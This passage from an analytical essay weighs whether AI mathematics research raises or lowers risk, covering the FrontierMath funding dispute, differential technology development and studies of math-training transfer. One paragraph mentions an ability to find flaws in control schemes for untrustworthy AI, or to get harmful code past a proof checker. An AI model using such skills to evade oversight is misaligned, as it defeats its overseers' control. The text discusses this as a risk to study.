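A more modest version of the argument is only that the methods carry over beyond mathematics. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes how three people at OpenAI got a model to gold-medal standard at the olympiad in two months, using general-purpose reinforcement learning for hard-to-verify tasks and no formal verification tools. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, stressed that the model was only predicting the next word, without any tools. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 442*, describes a broader move from specialised mathematics models to general ones with the right tools. He cites Numina-Lean-Agent, a system built on general models, which solved every problem in the 2025 Putnam, a very hard university competition.

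A method that works when answers are hard to verify could also help with planning or persuasion, where no proof assistant can check the work. That is a good reason to expect companies to reuse the method. But only experiments can measure how much practice on mathematics improves a model's other skills.

Many mathematicians doubt that gains in mathematics improve AI's general reasoning much. In June 2026 a group of them published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which objects to companies using particular mathematical tasks to measure their products' general reasoning. The Next Web (2026) reports that the declaration describes formal proofs as an "effectively unlimited source of feedback" for training AI, but expresses scepticism that the resulting skill will extend to general reasoning. In Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*,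 the mathematician Portegies says companies exaggerate when they suggest that a model that can solve mathematics problems can solve everything.

The declaration also protests that companies sell some of the resulting models for warfare and mass surveillance. This objection is in tension with its doubts about transfer, because if skill at proofs carries over poorly to other tasks, training on proofs does little to make a model better at surveillance. Mathematicians may still object to working with a company that sells such models, but that is a different complaint from saying that mathematics makes the models dangerous.

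### What Harmonic and Axiom expect

Companies that specialise in mathematical AI are more confident that mathematical skill will transfer to other fields. Achim says Harmonic's "bet" is that AI will resemble people, who tend to do well in science and engineering if they become very good at mathematics. He does not expect it to write the best history essays straight away. His co-founder Vlad Tenev found programming and contracts easy after studying abstract algebra, and his intuition is that AI should be similar. Tenev told Sequoia Capital that "anything is in scope" in the long run, even the history essay, but Achim did not commit himself to that view.

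Carina Hong, the founder of Axiom, says that "math is AGI". In Madrona's *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*, she calls mathematics and code "twins" in the Curry–Howard sense. She wants to move from mathematics to checking software and computer chips, then to physical engineering, and then to everything else. Mathematics appeals to her partly because it is "kind of free", while data about chips and software is commercially valuable. But she says mathematical training will not produce a good poet.

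These plans weaken the claim that mathematical AI is safe because it is narrow. That claim depends on developers choosing to limit their provers to mathematics. Harmonic and Axiom are among the companies that come closest to doing so, yet both want their systems to work in other areas too. A prover that is harmless today may not remain so if its owner adapts it for another market.

The founders' hopes are much weaker evidence that transfer works. Sequoia Capital and Madrona are venture capital firms, and Madrona has invested in Axiom from the start, so everyone in these conversations has a reason to describe a large market. Tenev is one person, and people who are good at mathematics may do well elsewhere because of general talent or education. Achim's only evidence about AI is that training on code improves reasoning scores, which doesn't show that training on mathematics would do the same.

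Hong says Axiom's prover scored 98.93% on a test of software verification in Lean, where two rival provers scored 11 or 12%. It also verified part of a circuit that was too large for standard tools. That proof took a few hundred lines, while most of its Putnam proofs ran to thousands. Both tasks are still theorem proving, so they show transfer only to similar tasks. They are also protective uses, which count towards P in the sum of risks and benefits.

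Harmonic's founders also believed that teaching a model mathematics directly would work better than waiting for ever larger general models to develop the skill. But the leading general models already do mathematics, so the concern about general ability does not depend on a specialist model becoming a general one.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Mathematicians can also contribute to AI progress by writing problems to test models. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems for measuring AI's mathematical ability. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email or put them in online editors. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25% of the problems, compared with 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

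In early 2025, an Epoch AI contractor known online as Meemi published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on LessWrong. According to the post, many contributors had not known who was funding the benchmark, and most people believed the problems would stay private. Meemi thought people deciding whether to work on a benchmark should know that it might help improve AI capabilities. According to AiNews, Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they did not know about OpenAI's special access and would have reconsidered taking part.

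Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in the discussion under the post. He wrote that OpenAI could see much of the data and that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing where the money came from. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI was keeping some back to test models independently.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then added that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising, for which it would receive only the problems. The contract kept Epoch AI from naming OpenAI to contributors, but not from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor. It therefore does not explain why many of them never heard that any AI company was involved.

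Some critics thought that a promise not to train on the problems did not address the main concern. A company that can run a benchmark whenever it likes can still try many small changes to its models and keep those that raise the score. If Epoch AI had kept the problems to itself and graded only finished models, OpenAI would have learned how well each model did but would have had much less help in improving the next.

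A sceptic in the discussion of *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* doubted that this made much difference, since OpenAI could have set aside some of its own training problems or hired mathematicians directly. A rough estimate under the original post supports this view. It puts the cost of the whole benchmark at $400,000 to $2 million, which OpenAI could easily afford. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". The contractor found that plausible for o3, because OpenAI had received the problems shortly before announcing the model.

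FrontierMath probably did little to speed up AI by itself. The complaint about consent is stronger, because contributors who worried about AI risk could not properly judge the risk of contributing without knowing who would use their work. The mathematician Lionel Levine had guessed from the start that an AI company was involved, probably OpenAI. He thought the project struck a worse balance between safety and capabilities than his other research, and he drafted a withdrawal email but never sent it. He later decided he had been right to stay, because he had learned from working on something with a direct impact, "even if the sign of the impact is ambiguous".

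By 2026 mathematicians were facing a larger version of this choice. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes senior researchers leaving universities for AI companies, some without having spent five minutes thinking about the risk of catastrophe. Its author thinks persuading many of them not to go would be much easier than getting them to work on alignment. One commenter says mathematics has so far mostly made things worse by helping developers increase capabilities with little regard for control. Another thinks controlling advanced AI will require a mathematical theory of minds, which nobody has yet. Both could be right, since developers are already using mathematics to make AI more capable without having that theory.

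## The case that timing and access decide the effect

A third group thinks that a gain in mathematics can raise or lower risk, depending on which abilities arrive first, who has them, and what would have happened anyway. Suppose an AI finds a weakness in the method that banks use to sign payments. If the banks learn about it first, they can replace the method and end up safer than before, but if thieves do, they can use it to forge payments.

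### Slowing the dangerous and speeding up the protective

The idea is much older than AI. Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, may have been the first to act on it. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and spread knowledge of siege defence to make aggressive war impractical.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its modern name, differential technological development, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined it as trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He thought people probably couldn't stop a technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. His main worry was nanotechnology, in particular tiny self-copying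 machines that could destroy the biosphere. He wanted defences in place before many independent powers could build them.

Bostrom also said that a development is neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally. He made an exception for developments by a country "we identify as responsible", which he counted as an advantage.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into advice for governments and research funders. Their model is clean energy, where the early arrival of one technology limits the harm from another. They recommend advancing three kinds of technology:

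- **Safety technologies** change the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal power station. For AI mathematics, this could be a monitor that detects when someone is using a prover to attack a code.
- **Defensive technologies** reduce the harm and leave the risky technology as it is. Software with a proof that it lacks certain flaws would be an example.
- **Substitutes** provide the same benefit with less risk. A specialised prover could replace a general model for people who only want theorems.

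The proposal became more modest in revision. The original abstract of *Differential technology development* called it a principle and said that applying it could still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. The December 2023 revision describes it as one lens for finding policy options. Both versions require someone to foresee what a technology will do and be able to change the timing of its arrival.

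Solar power shows that people can sometimes change the timing of a technology. Sandberg notes that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total volume shipped. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by about 89%. People who invest while the technology is still uncompetitive can therefore make it competitive sooner. Sandberg considers solar power a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or the Moon landings, which used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

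Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version called d/acc in 2023. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. In an essay quoted at length in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023), Buterin argues that the pursuit of profit will not automatically lead to the right technologies. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he also insists that protection should not give central authorities more power. He thinks that when attack is easy, somebody may offer to protect everyone else and then stay in charge permanently.

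### The exposure gap

A small model with invented numbers shows how timing can decide the effect. Suppose a dangerous ability will arrive in 30 months, and the people who need protection from it will have that protection in 36 months. They are exposed for the six months in between, which is the exposure gap. A gain in AI mathematics then brings the danger forward by *a* months and the protection forward by *s* months:

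gap = (36 − s) − (30 − a) = 6 + a − s

| *a* | *s* | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Exposure gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | month 30 | month 36 | 6 months |
| 4 | 10 | month 26 | month 26 | none |
| 10 | 4 | month 20 | month 32 | 12 months |
| 10 | 10 | month 20 | month 26 | 6 months |

The gain closes the gap when *a* is 4 and *s* is 10, and doubles it when *a* is 10 and *s* is 4. When both are 10, the gap stays at six months, which is roughly what Bostrom meant by neutral. We can't determine which row applies just from knowing that AI has become much better at proving theorems.

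Readers of *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a post from the period when AI models often wrote convincing but false proofs, disagreed about this. The post proposed making models less prone to such errors, partly so that they could help with the mathematics of AI safety. One defender imagined that the proposal would bring the helpful abilities forward by three days for every day it brought the dangerous ones forward. At that ratio, a gain with *a* = 3 and *s* = 9 would close the six-month gap.

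A critic thought the ratio was one to one, because dangerous AI also needs a correct understanding of complicated subjects. In that case *a* always equals *s*, and the gap stays at six months however large the gain. The critic added that if safety researchers needed only better AI, they could just wait six months for it. Waiting would not help, since everyone else would have the better AI too.

Even if people knew *a* and *s*, the model would leave out how dangerous the gap is. If each month of exposure carries a 1% chance of disaster, the total chance over a 12-month gap is about 11%. A three-month gap at 4% a month is about as risky. The model also leaves out the size of the harm, so a run of stolen payments counts the same as the loss of a city. One LessWrong commenter objected to Buterin's optimism for a similar reason, arguing that people dealt with smog, acid rain and the hole in the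 ozone layer years after the problems appeared, but a first mistake with very advanced AI might leave nobody able to deal with it.

The model also leaves out lost preparation time. Suppose a government needs 24 months to pass a law and hire the people to enforce it. In the original case, it would be ready six months before the danger arrives, but only two months before if *a* is 4, and four months too late if *a* is 10. These figures are the same even if *s* is 16 and the exposure gap is zero. Faster AI may help engineers protect software sooner, but it does much less to speed up a legislature that has to hold hearings and votes.

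Buterin says the criticism he found most compelling was about lack of time. If AI with the full range of human abilities is three years away, and superintelligence three years after that, speeding up good technologies won't be enough, and governments will have to slow down dangerous ones too. His first answer is legal liability, preferably for the people who use AI. If he became convinced the world needed something stronger, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. For example, industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week.

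In the model, a 12-month pause would close even the 12-month gap if it delayed only the danger. But AI mathematics needs the same chips, so if the protection consists of proofs that a large model has to find, the pause delays the protection too, and the gap may hardly change. A pause would still give governments more time.

### Who has the ability

When an attack is invented often matters less than when many people can use it. Protection also reaches people at different times. If a large bank installs safer software in month 26 and a small hospital installs it in month 44, an attack that becomes available in month 26 leaves the hospital exposed for 18 months and the bank not at all.

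Access to mathematics is hard to limit. Sandberg looked at many attempts to ban or control technologies and found that bans and controls tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, and when a single authority makes the decisions. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. In the 1990s, the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but algorithms and code were too easy to copy.

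Governments can control who has the strongest AI provers for a while, because training a leading model needs expensive equipment that only a few companies own. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the related example of ASML, a Dutch company with an effective monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States has used that monopoly to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks it might last well over a decade. But the results of AI mathematics are much easier to copy, since a method of attack may fit on a few pages.

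People who agree that access matters disagree about who should have it. Bostrom was comfortable with an advantage for responsible countries, and he listed surveillance among the technologies that could reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. Buterin wants protection that works without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge", and he points to Covid, which he thinks may have come from research that major governments funded. For AI mathematics, Bostrom's approach would favour keeping the best provers with a few trusted companies, and Buterin's giving defenders everywhere the means to use them. Buterin's approach protects the small hospital sooner, but it may also give attackers the prover sooner.

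### Whether anyone can tell what protects

The main objection to differential progress is that people are bad at predicting which technologies will protect them. Sandberg gives two examples that count against his own position. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used it in their stealth bomber project.

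Nielsen goes further and doubts that people could agree on what protects them even if they knew how a technology would work. Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles, though it sounded defensive, would make an American first strike more likely, since the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Weapons kept for striking back after a nuclear attack can devastate a country, yet their purpose is to deter an attack. Nielsen regards vaccines as clearly protective overall, but an army could vaccinate its own side before releasing a disease.

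Nielsen finds another example in Bostrom's 2002 paper, which recommended developing superintelligence early. Bostrom argued that superintelligence would speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the time between dangerous machines and the defences against them. Nielsen replies that this is "not obvious at all", since a superintelligence that helped attackers more than defenders would make things worse. He suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective. In the model's terms, Bostrom assumed that *s* would be larger than *a*.

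Sandberg answers that prediction is often unreliable but sometimes possible. It is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists knew that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. Sandberg's clearest case of differential progress is the effort to replace today's codes before quantum computers can break them, where the threat is specific and the new codes protect against it directly.

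He admits that the approach is least likely to work for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects. Differential progress may therefore be a poor way to judge whether AI mathematics as a whole is protective. It may still be useful for choosing between particular uses, such as checking the software in a pacemaker or looking for weaknesses in a widely used code.

### What would have happened anyway

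A gain matters only to the extent that it changes when things happen. Under Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. If he is right, nobody can permanently prevent a dangerous mathematical discovery, though people may be able to delay it or prepare for it.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research group Forethought, argues that small changes in timing can matter a great deal while AI is improving quickly, because they can let a protective ability arrive before a dangerous one. It recommends speeding up AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and AI safety research. People could do this by collecting training data, designing tests of how well the tools work, or persuading companies to provide computing power. They could also make the tools easier to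 use, so that they can be adopted as soon as the underlying AI is good enough.

Forethought expects that efforts to speed up a tool could gain only weeks or months for the most profitable uses, but many months or even years for uses with weaker commercial incentives. It also points out that one group can often speed up a helpful tool by itself, while delaying a harmful one may require many groups to agree. If 20 laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to release something dangerous, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 64%. Sandberg notes that having many independent decision-makers also helps protective projects, since a useful project needs only one funder to see its value.

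### The debate about shared bottlenecks

The 2026 LessWrong debate about training AI in the conceptual skills that alignment needs fits the same model. The opening post argued that a lack of these skills also limits AI research, so improving them would raise *a* as well as *s*.

The instruction "let's think step by step" improved models' performance on many kinds of tasks and motivated the training methods behind today's reasoning models, though it had looked like a harmless way to get better answers. A technique that makes AI better at philosophy might similarly improve it at other tasks. Faster progress would also leave less time for work that AI can't speed up much, such as campaigning for a pause or raising money for a new safety method.

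The respondent who disputed the overlap also thought it does little harm, because outsiders add little to what AI companies already do. In a separate discussion, another person guessed that adding 10% more people to AI capabilities work would speed up progress by perhaps 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and much depends on computing power. In the model, that speedup would bring the danger forward from month 30 to about month 29. Most safety projects are far smaller than a 10% increase in the capabilities workforce.

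The post raised a possible contradiction among three beliefs that people seemed to hold: that abilities useful for safety are easy to improve, that they overlap with general abilities, and that companies have already found all the easy improvements to general abilities. The respondent saw no contradiction, because a model can have a skill and fail to use it in an unfamiliar subject. While working on a dataset about decision theory, the respondent had seen older Claude models justify a choice by stating that 0 is greater than 1, and did not remember the models making that kind of mistake when doing mathematics elsewhere. A few examples might fix this without making the models any better at arithmetic.

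A small outside group can reasonably argue that its work changes little because others would do it anyway, but this argument is weak for a leading company. If every company trains its models harder because its rivals would do so anyway, their combined effect can be large even though each could truthfully call its own contribution small. Nielsen remarks that people who justify building advanced AI by asking what happens if China does it first have "already ceded a lot of agency to a superhuman entity".

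### What this means for mathematics

The redundancy argument applies especially well to mathematics, because companies already train on it as hard as they can. A mathematician who writes a few hundred more problems probably changes neither *a* nor *s* by much. This equally weakens the claim that such work is dangerous and the claim that it makes the world safer.

The shared-bottleneck argument is harder to apply because it depends on what limits each field. If safety researchers are waiting for proofs while AI researchers are waiting for experiments and computing power, better provers help safety more. But the respondent's own account of creativity suggests that mathematics could also help AI research. A company can have a model attempt a problem a billion times and reward the one attempt that contains a clever new idea, as long as a computer can recognise success. The respondent expects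 this to make models more creative in both mathematics and AI research, but much less so in philosophy, where nobody can reliably pick out the good attempt. On this account, it is safer for outsiders to improve models at philosophy than at mathematics, although companies are improving them at mathematics anyway.

Outsiders can probably change more by working on what companies neglect. Kumar's proposal to turn safety questions into theorems is one candidate, since few customers ask for it. Another is to write exact specifications for the old software that hospitals and water companies rely on. Such work raises *s* and should have little effect on *a*, because it uses provers that already exist.

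The respondent worried mainly about a different sort of neglected ability, one that could help an AI take power but is far from anything companies are trying to train. The respondent's example was skill at finding flaws in the schemes developers use to control untrustworthy AI. Because nobody else is working on this skill, a small group could make it arrive much sooner. The closest equivalent in mathematics may be a model trained to find where a formal specification differs from what its author meant. Reviewers badly need that help, but an AI trying to get harmful code past a proof checker would need the same skill.

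## Whether training on mathematics improves coding, science and planning

Harmonic and Axiom expect mathematical skill to carry over to other work, while the Leiden Declaration expresses doubt. Researchers can test this by training a model on mathematics alone and measuring whether it improves at other tasks. The result affects the estimate of S, the harm from other abilities that come with mathematical ability. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, coding and science usually improved, by amounts that varied a lot with the model and the training. The evidence on planning is much weaker than it first appears.

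### An audit of existing models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight models that did well at mathematics. They gave each model twelve tests: four in mathematics, four in other kinds of reasoning (coding, science, planning and health-care exams), and four that needed little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage. They then compared each model with the one it was built from.

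They concluded that most of the models failed to transfer their gains, but 14 of the 15 models whose transfer scores they list improved on the other reasoning tests. Most of the failures were on tests that needed little reasoning, where all nine models trained by imitation got worse and five of the six trained by reinforcement learning got better. Coding and planning matter more for risk than answering questions about a passage does.

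The audit is also a poor guide to which training method transfers better. All six reinforcement-trained models started from base models, which have only learned to predict text, while seven of the nine imitation-trained models started from versions that had already learned to follow instructions. A base model often loses marks because it doesn't answer in the form a test requires, so it has more to gain from almost any further training.

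### One base model trained on mathematics alone

To remove that difference, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 47,000 mathematics problems and no other subject. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, making 16 attempts at each problem and receiving rewards for correct final answers. A second copy imitated a larger model's solutions, which contained long passages of reasoning, and a third imitated shorter solutions from the same model. The team discarded any solution with a wrong answer.

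These are the percentages each copy scored:

| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
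| HeadQA (health-care exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the programming score by 10.9 points and the science score by 15.1. Training the model to imitate long reasoning raised the science score almost as much but lowered the programming score.

Scores on the health-care exams barely changed, perhaps because those exams depend more on remembered facts. In the audit, DAPO-Qwen-32B, a reinforcement-trained model, gained 24 points on programming and almost 19 on science, but its health-care score fell slightly. Mathematical training seems to help a model reason with facts it has already learned, without teaching it much about medicine. This limits how much the training helps with dangerous work that depends on specialist facts.

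The two methods also changed the model's writing by very different amounts. The team measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word:

divergence = Σ p(word) × log [p(word) / q(word)]

Here p comes from one model and q from the other, and the divergence is zero when they agree. On a set of mathematics problems, the copy that imitated short solutions had a divergence of 0.372 from the base model, and the reinforcement-trained copy had a divergence of 0.084. If the base model gave each of two words a 50% chance, a divergence of 0.37 would be like moving those chances to 90% and 10%, and a divergence of 0.08 would be like moving them to 70% and 30%.

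When asked for a resignation email, the model trained with reinforcement learning wrote one. The model trained to imitate long reasoning treated the request like a mathematics problem and repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens. It had learned to reason this way in training and did so even where it did not help.

The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the better transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own attempts. If so, supervised learning can also transfer well, as long as the model itself generates the examples. The finding matters for risk because AI companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, an on-policy method, to train models on mathematics. Reinforcement learning improves a general model's mathematics while preserving its other skills.

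### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarised each model's transfer in a single number, the Transferability Index. For each test, they first calculated the relative gain:

relative gain = (new score − old score) / old score

They averaged these gains within each group of tests, and then divided one average by the other:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

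A positive index means the model improved on the other tests as well as on mathematics, and an index of 100 means the average relative gains on the two were equal.

For the reinforcement-trained model, the relative gain on AIME24 is (55.7 − 13.0) / 13.0 = 3.28. The gains on the other three mathematics tests are 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, so the average across all four is 1.76. On the other reasoning tests, the gains are 0.37 for programming, 0.35 for science, 0.07 for health care and 5.11 for planning, which average 1.48. The index is therefore about 84.

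The July 2025 preprint gives 79.6 instead. For the model that imitated long reasoning, the formula gives about 86, but the preprint prints 68.6, which is also the model's planning score, so somebody may have copied the wrong number. With the corrected figures, the imitation-trained model has a slightly higher index than the reinforcement-trained one, which reverses the preprint's order. The preprint also prints an average of 60.0 for the reinforcement-trained model on these four tests, although its scores average 51.0. The individual scores appear twice in the preprint and match, so the errors seem confined to the summary figures.

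A more serious problem is that planning accounts for 87% of the reinforcement-trained model's total relative gain on the other reasoning tests. The planning score started at only 10.7, so its 54.7-point gain is more than five times the starting score. Without planning, the index falls from 84 to 15 for reinforcement learning and from 86 to about −0.5 for imitation. Reinforcement learning then scores higher again, but with much less transfer than the original index suggests.

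The index can also be high because a model barely improved at mathematics. The copy that imitated short solutions has an index of 741.5, by far the highest of the three, because the formula divides by its relative gain in mathematics, which averaged only 0.18. Conversely, DAPO-Qwen-32B made large gains in programming and science but has an index of only 15.8, because its score on one mathematics test rose from 3.7 to 34.7. The formula does not work for a base model that scores zero on a test, as two in the audit did.

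For concerns about what a model can do, the relevant measure is the change in each score. A model that gains 24 points on programming is more capable than before, even if it gained far more in mathematics.

### Whether the model learned to plan

ACPBench tests the basic steps of planning in 13 standard planning problems, and Huan and colleagues used only its multiple-choice questions. Random guessing would score 25% with four options per question, and 11% even with nine. The base model scored 10.7%, so it was probably failing to give answers in a form the grading program could read. Another base model in the audit, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.3%.

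The model that imitated short solutions provides the best evidence that most of the jump in planning scores came from a change in form. Its AIME24 score rose by 3 points, less than one problem on a 30-problem test, yet its planning score rose by 58.6 points. If better mathematical reasoning had caused the planning gains, this model's planning score should have risen much less than those of the other two.

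General instruction training, which is not specifically mathematical, has a similar effect. It raised the planning score of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model from 42.1 to 72.1 and that of the 7-billion-parameter model from 26.8 to 57.5, a gain of about 30 points in each case.

A fairer test of transfer compares the trained models with one that already follows instructions. Three imitation-trained models in the audit started from that 32-billion-parameter instruction-following version and gained 2, 6 and 11 points on planning. DAPO-Qwen-32B, which started from the base model, reached 86.1, 14 points more than the instruction-following version. The models' developers used different training data, so these comparisons are rough. They suggest a real but modest improvement, far smaller than the jump from 10.7 to 65.4.

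The same doubt applies to other tests, though less strongly. A different team tested Qwen3-14B-Base on the same version of LiveCodeBench and got 37.5, where Huan and colleagues had got 29.7. That difference of 7.8 points equals most of the gain from reinforcement learning, so a score from one study should not serve as the baseline for another. The gain may still be real, because the trained model might also have scored higher under the other team's conditions.

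### Imitation works better with more training

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable view of imitation in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions. After one pass through the problems, they saw much the same pattern as Huan and colleagues had after one and a half passes. Mathematics had improved a lot, but gains elsewhere were small or negative. They then continued training to eight passes.

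By the end of training, the programming score had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 and the science score from 44.1 to 63.3. Some scores fell before they rose, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that gains from imitation do not transfer. Early in training, the model wrote very long answers and kept exploring unproductive approaches. Later its answers became shorter and more accurate, and the correct ones contained more checking.

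The team also tested whether repetition mattered or only the number of updates. With the update count and batch size fixed, they compared eight passes through 2,500 problems with one pass through 20,000. The model trained on repeated problems scored higher, with 51.7 against 45.4 on programming and 59.9 against 46.8 on science. But overtraining, with sixteen passes and a high learning rate that never fell, made the model worse at most things, including mathematics.

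These results count against the strongest reading of the on-policy explanation, because skills transferred widely even though the solutions came from a larger model and the training was therefore not on-policy. Learning from its own attempts may help a model keep its other abilities, but it isn't necessary for transfer. Somebody with modest computing resources could get much of the effect by training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, whereas Huan and colleagues' reinforcement learning run needed more than a million attempts at problems.

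The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. Training on the same data for the same number of passes raised the programming score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 1.9 points and that of the 14-billion-parameter model by 17.6 points. Their science scores rose by 8.8 and 19.2 points, respectively. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without learning to use it. The leading companies' models are far stronger than either of these, so tests on small models may understate the transfer. But the leading models have already learned to reason at length, so they may have less to gain from this training.

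Training on mathematics could also make a model worse at programming. When the 14-billion-parameter model imitated lower-quality mathematical solutions, its programming score fell from 37.5 to 20.4. The effect therefore depends on the kind of mathematical training. Even the successful training weakened the models' resistance to harmful requests.

### What carries over

One possible explanation is that mathematics teaches facts and methods that are useful in other subjects. Another is that it teaches a way of working, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back after a mistake. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation.

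Ren and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It involves almost no advanced mathematics and no science. They trained the 14-billion-parameter model to imitate long solutions to the game, including their false starts and corrections. The model's score rose from 14.7 to 41.7 on contest mathematics, from 44.1 to 53.0 on science, and from 37.5 to 43.8 on programming.

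They also removed the long reasoning from their ordinary mathematics solutions, leaving only the final explanations. Training on these shortened solutions, with the same problems and correct answers, raised science scores by only 4.2 points and programming scores by 2.8. It helped less than training on a toy game with the reasoning left in.

This helps explain an older negative result. In 2024, *Math for AI* compared several ways of teaching models mathematics and tested them in seven areas of reasoning. Training on mathematics problem sets designed around benchmarks did not significantly improve broad reasoning, although extensive further training on mathematical text did help. The long worked reasoning that models now learn from was scarce at the time, as the paper notes.

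According to *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), a model trained to imitate incorrect mathematical solutions made broader gains than one trained on correct solutions, which improved at mathematics but showed little transfer to other reasoning. Incorrect solutions can still contain many sensible steps, so discarding them all may remove some of the training data that transfers best.

Transfer also works in the other direction, from puzzles to mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions and trained it further only on constraint puzzles, in which a solution must satisfy several rules at once. Its score on a set of hard olympiad-style problems rose from 16.0% to 36.0%.

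That score counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds. This is generous, since a model with a 1% chance on each independent attempt has a 28% chance of at least one success. But the score shows which problems a model can solve at least occasionally, and it is realistic when a checker can pick out the successful attempt.

The first stage of training, imitating puzzle solutions, added 7 points, and the second, ordinary reinforcement learning, added another 6. Reinforcement learning taught the model to build longer chains of calculation and checking, but also made it less likely to propose a hypothesis or go back and try something else. The team therefore added a reward for unusual correct solutions. The new version restored some of the lost habits and scored 7 points higher than the ordinary one. Reinforcement learning can thus narrow a model's reasoning while raising its scores,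 and the choice of reward affects how much it narrows.

Mathematics and programming are especially close. Ren and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 programming problems instead of mathematics. The programming score reached 66.9, compared with 55.1 after mathematical training. Since the base model started at 37.5, mathematics gave

(55.1 − 37.5) / (66.9 − 37.5) = 0.60

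or 60% of the gain from training on programming directly. The reverse transfer was stronger still. Programming problems raised the contest mathematics score from 14.7 to 60.3, while mathematics problems raised it to 66.0, so programming gave 89% of the direct gain. The two sets of solutions came from different collections, so some of the difference may reflect their quality.

These ratios are more useful than the Transferability Index because they compare how much an ability improves as a side effect of other training with how much it improves when trained directly. Here, a company would improve a model's programming more by training it on programming than on mathematics. Mathematical training still raises S, but training on programming or puzzles instead would probably produce a similar general improvement. Limiting mathematical training alone would therefore do little to slow progress in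 the other abilities it improves.

Even with reinforcement learning, training a model on one subject does not always improve its performance on others. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on one subject at a time and tested them on several. The models improved a lot on tasks similar to their training, but the gains elsewhere were inconsistent and sometimes vanished in subjects that called for a different pattern of reasoning. This fits the idea that working habits transfer. Checking each step helps with programming much as it helps with proofs, but it may do little for a task where nobody can say which steps are correct.

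### Why scores rise together

Models that do well at mathematics usually do well at programming too. Larger models trained on more data tend to be better at both, so this correlation would appear even if mathematical training had no effect on programming.

A simple model shows how. Suppose each AI model has a general strength *g*, which depends on its size and data, and two separate skills, *u* for mathematics and *v* for programming:

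mathematics score = *g* + *u*

programming score = *g* + *v*

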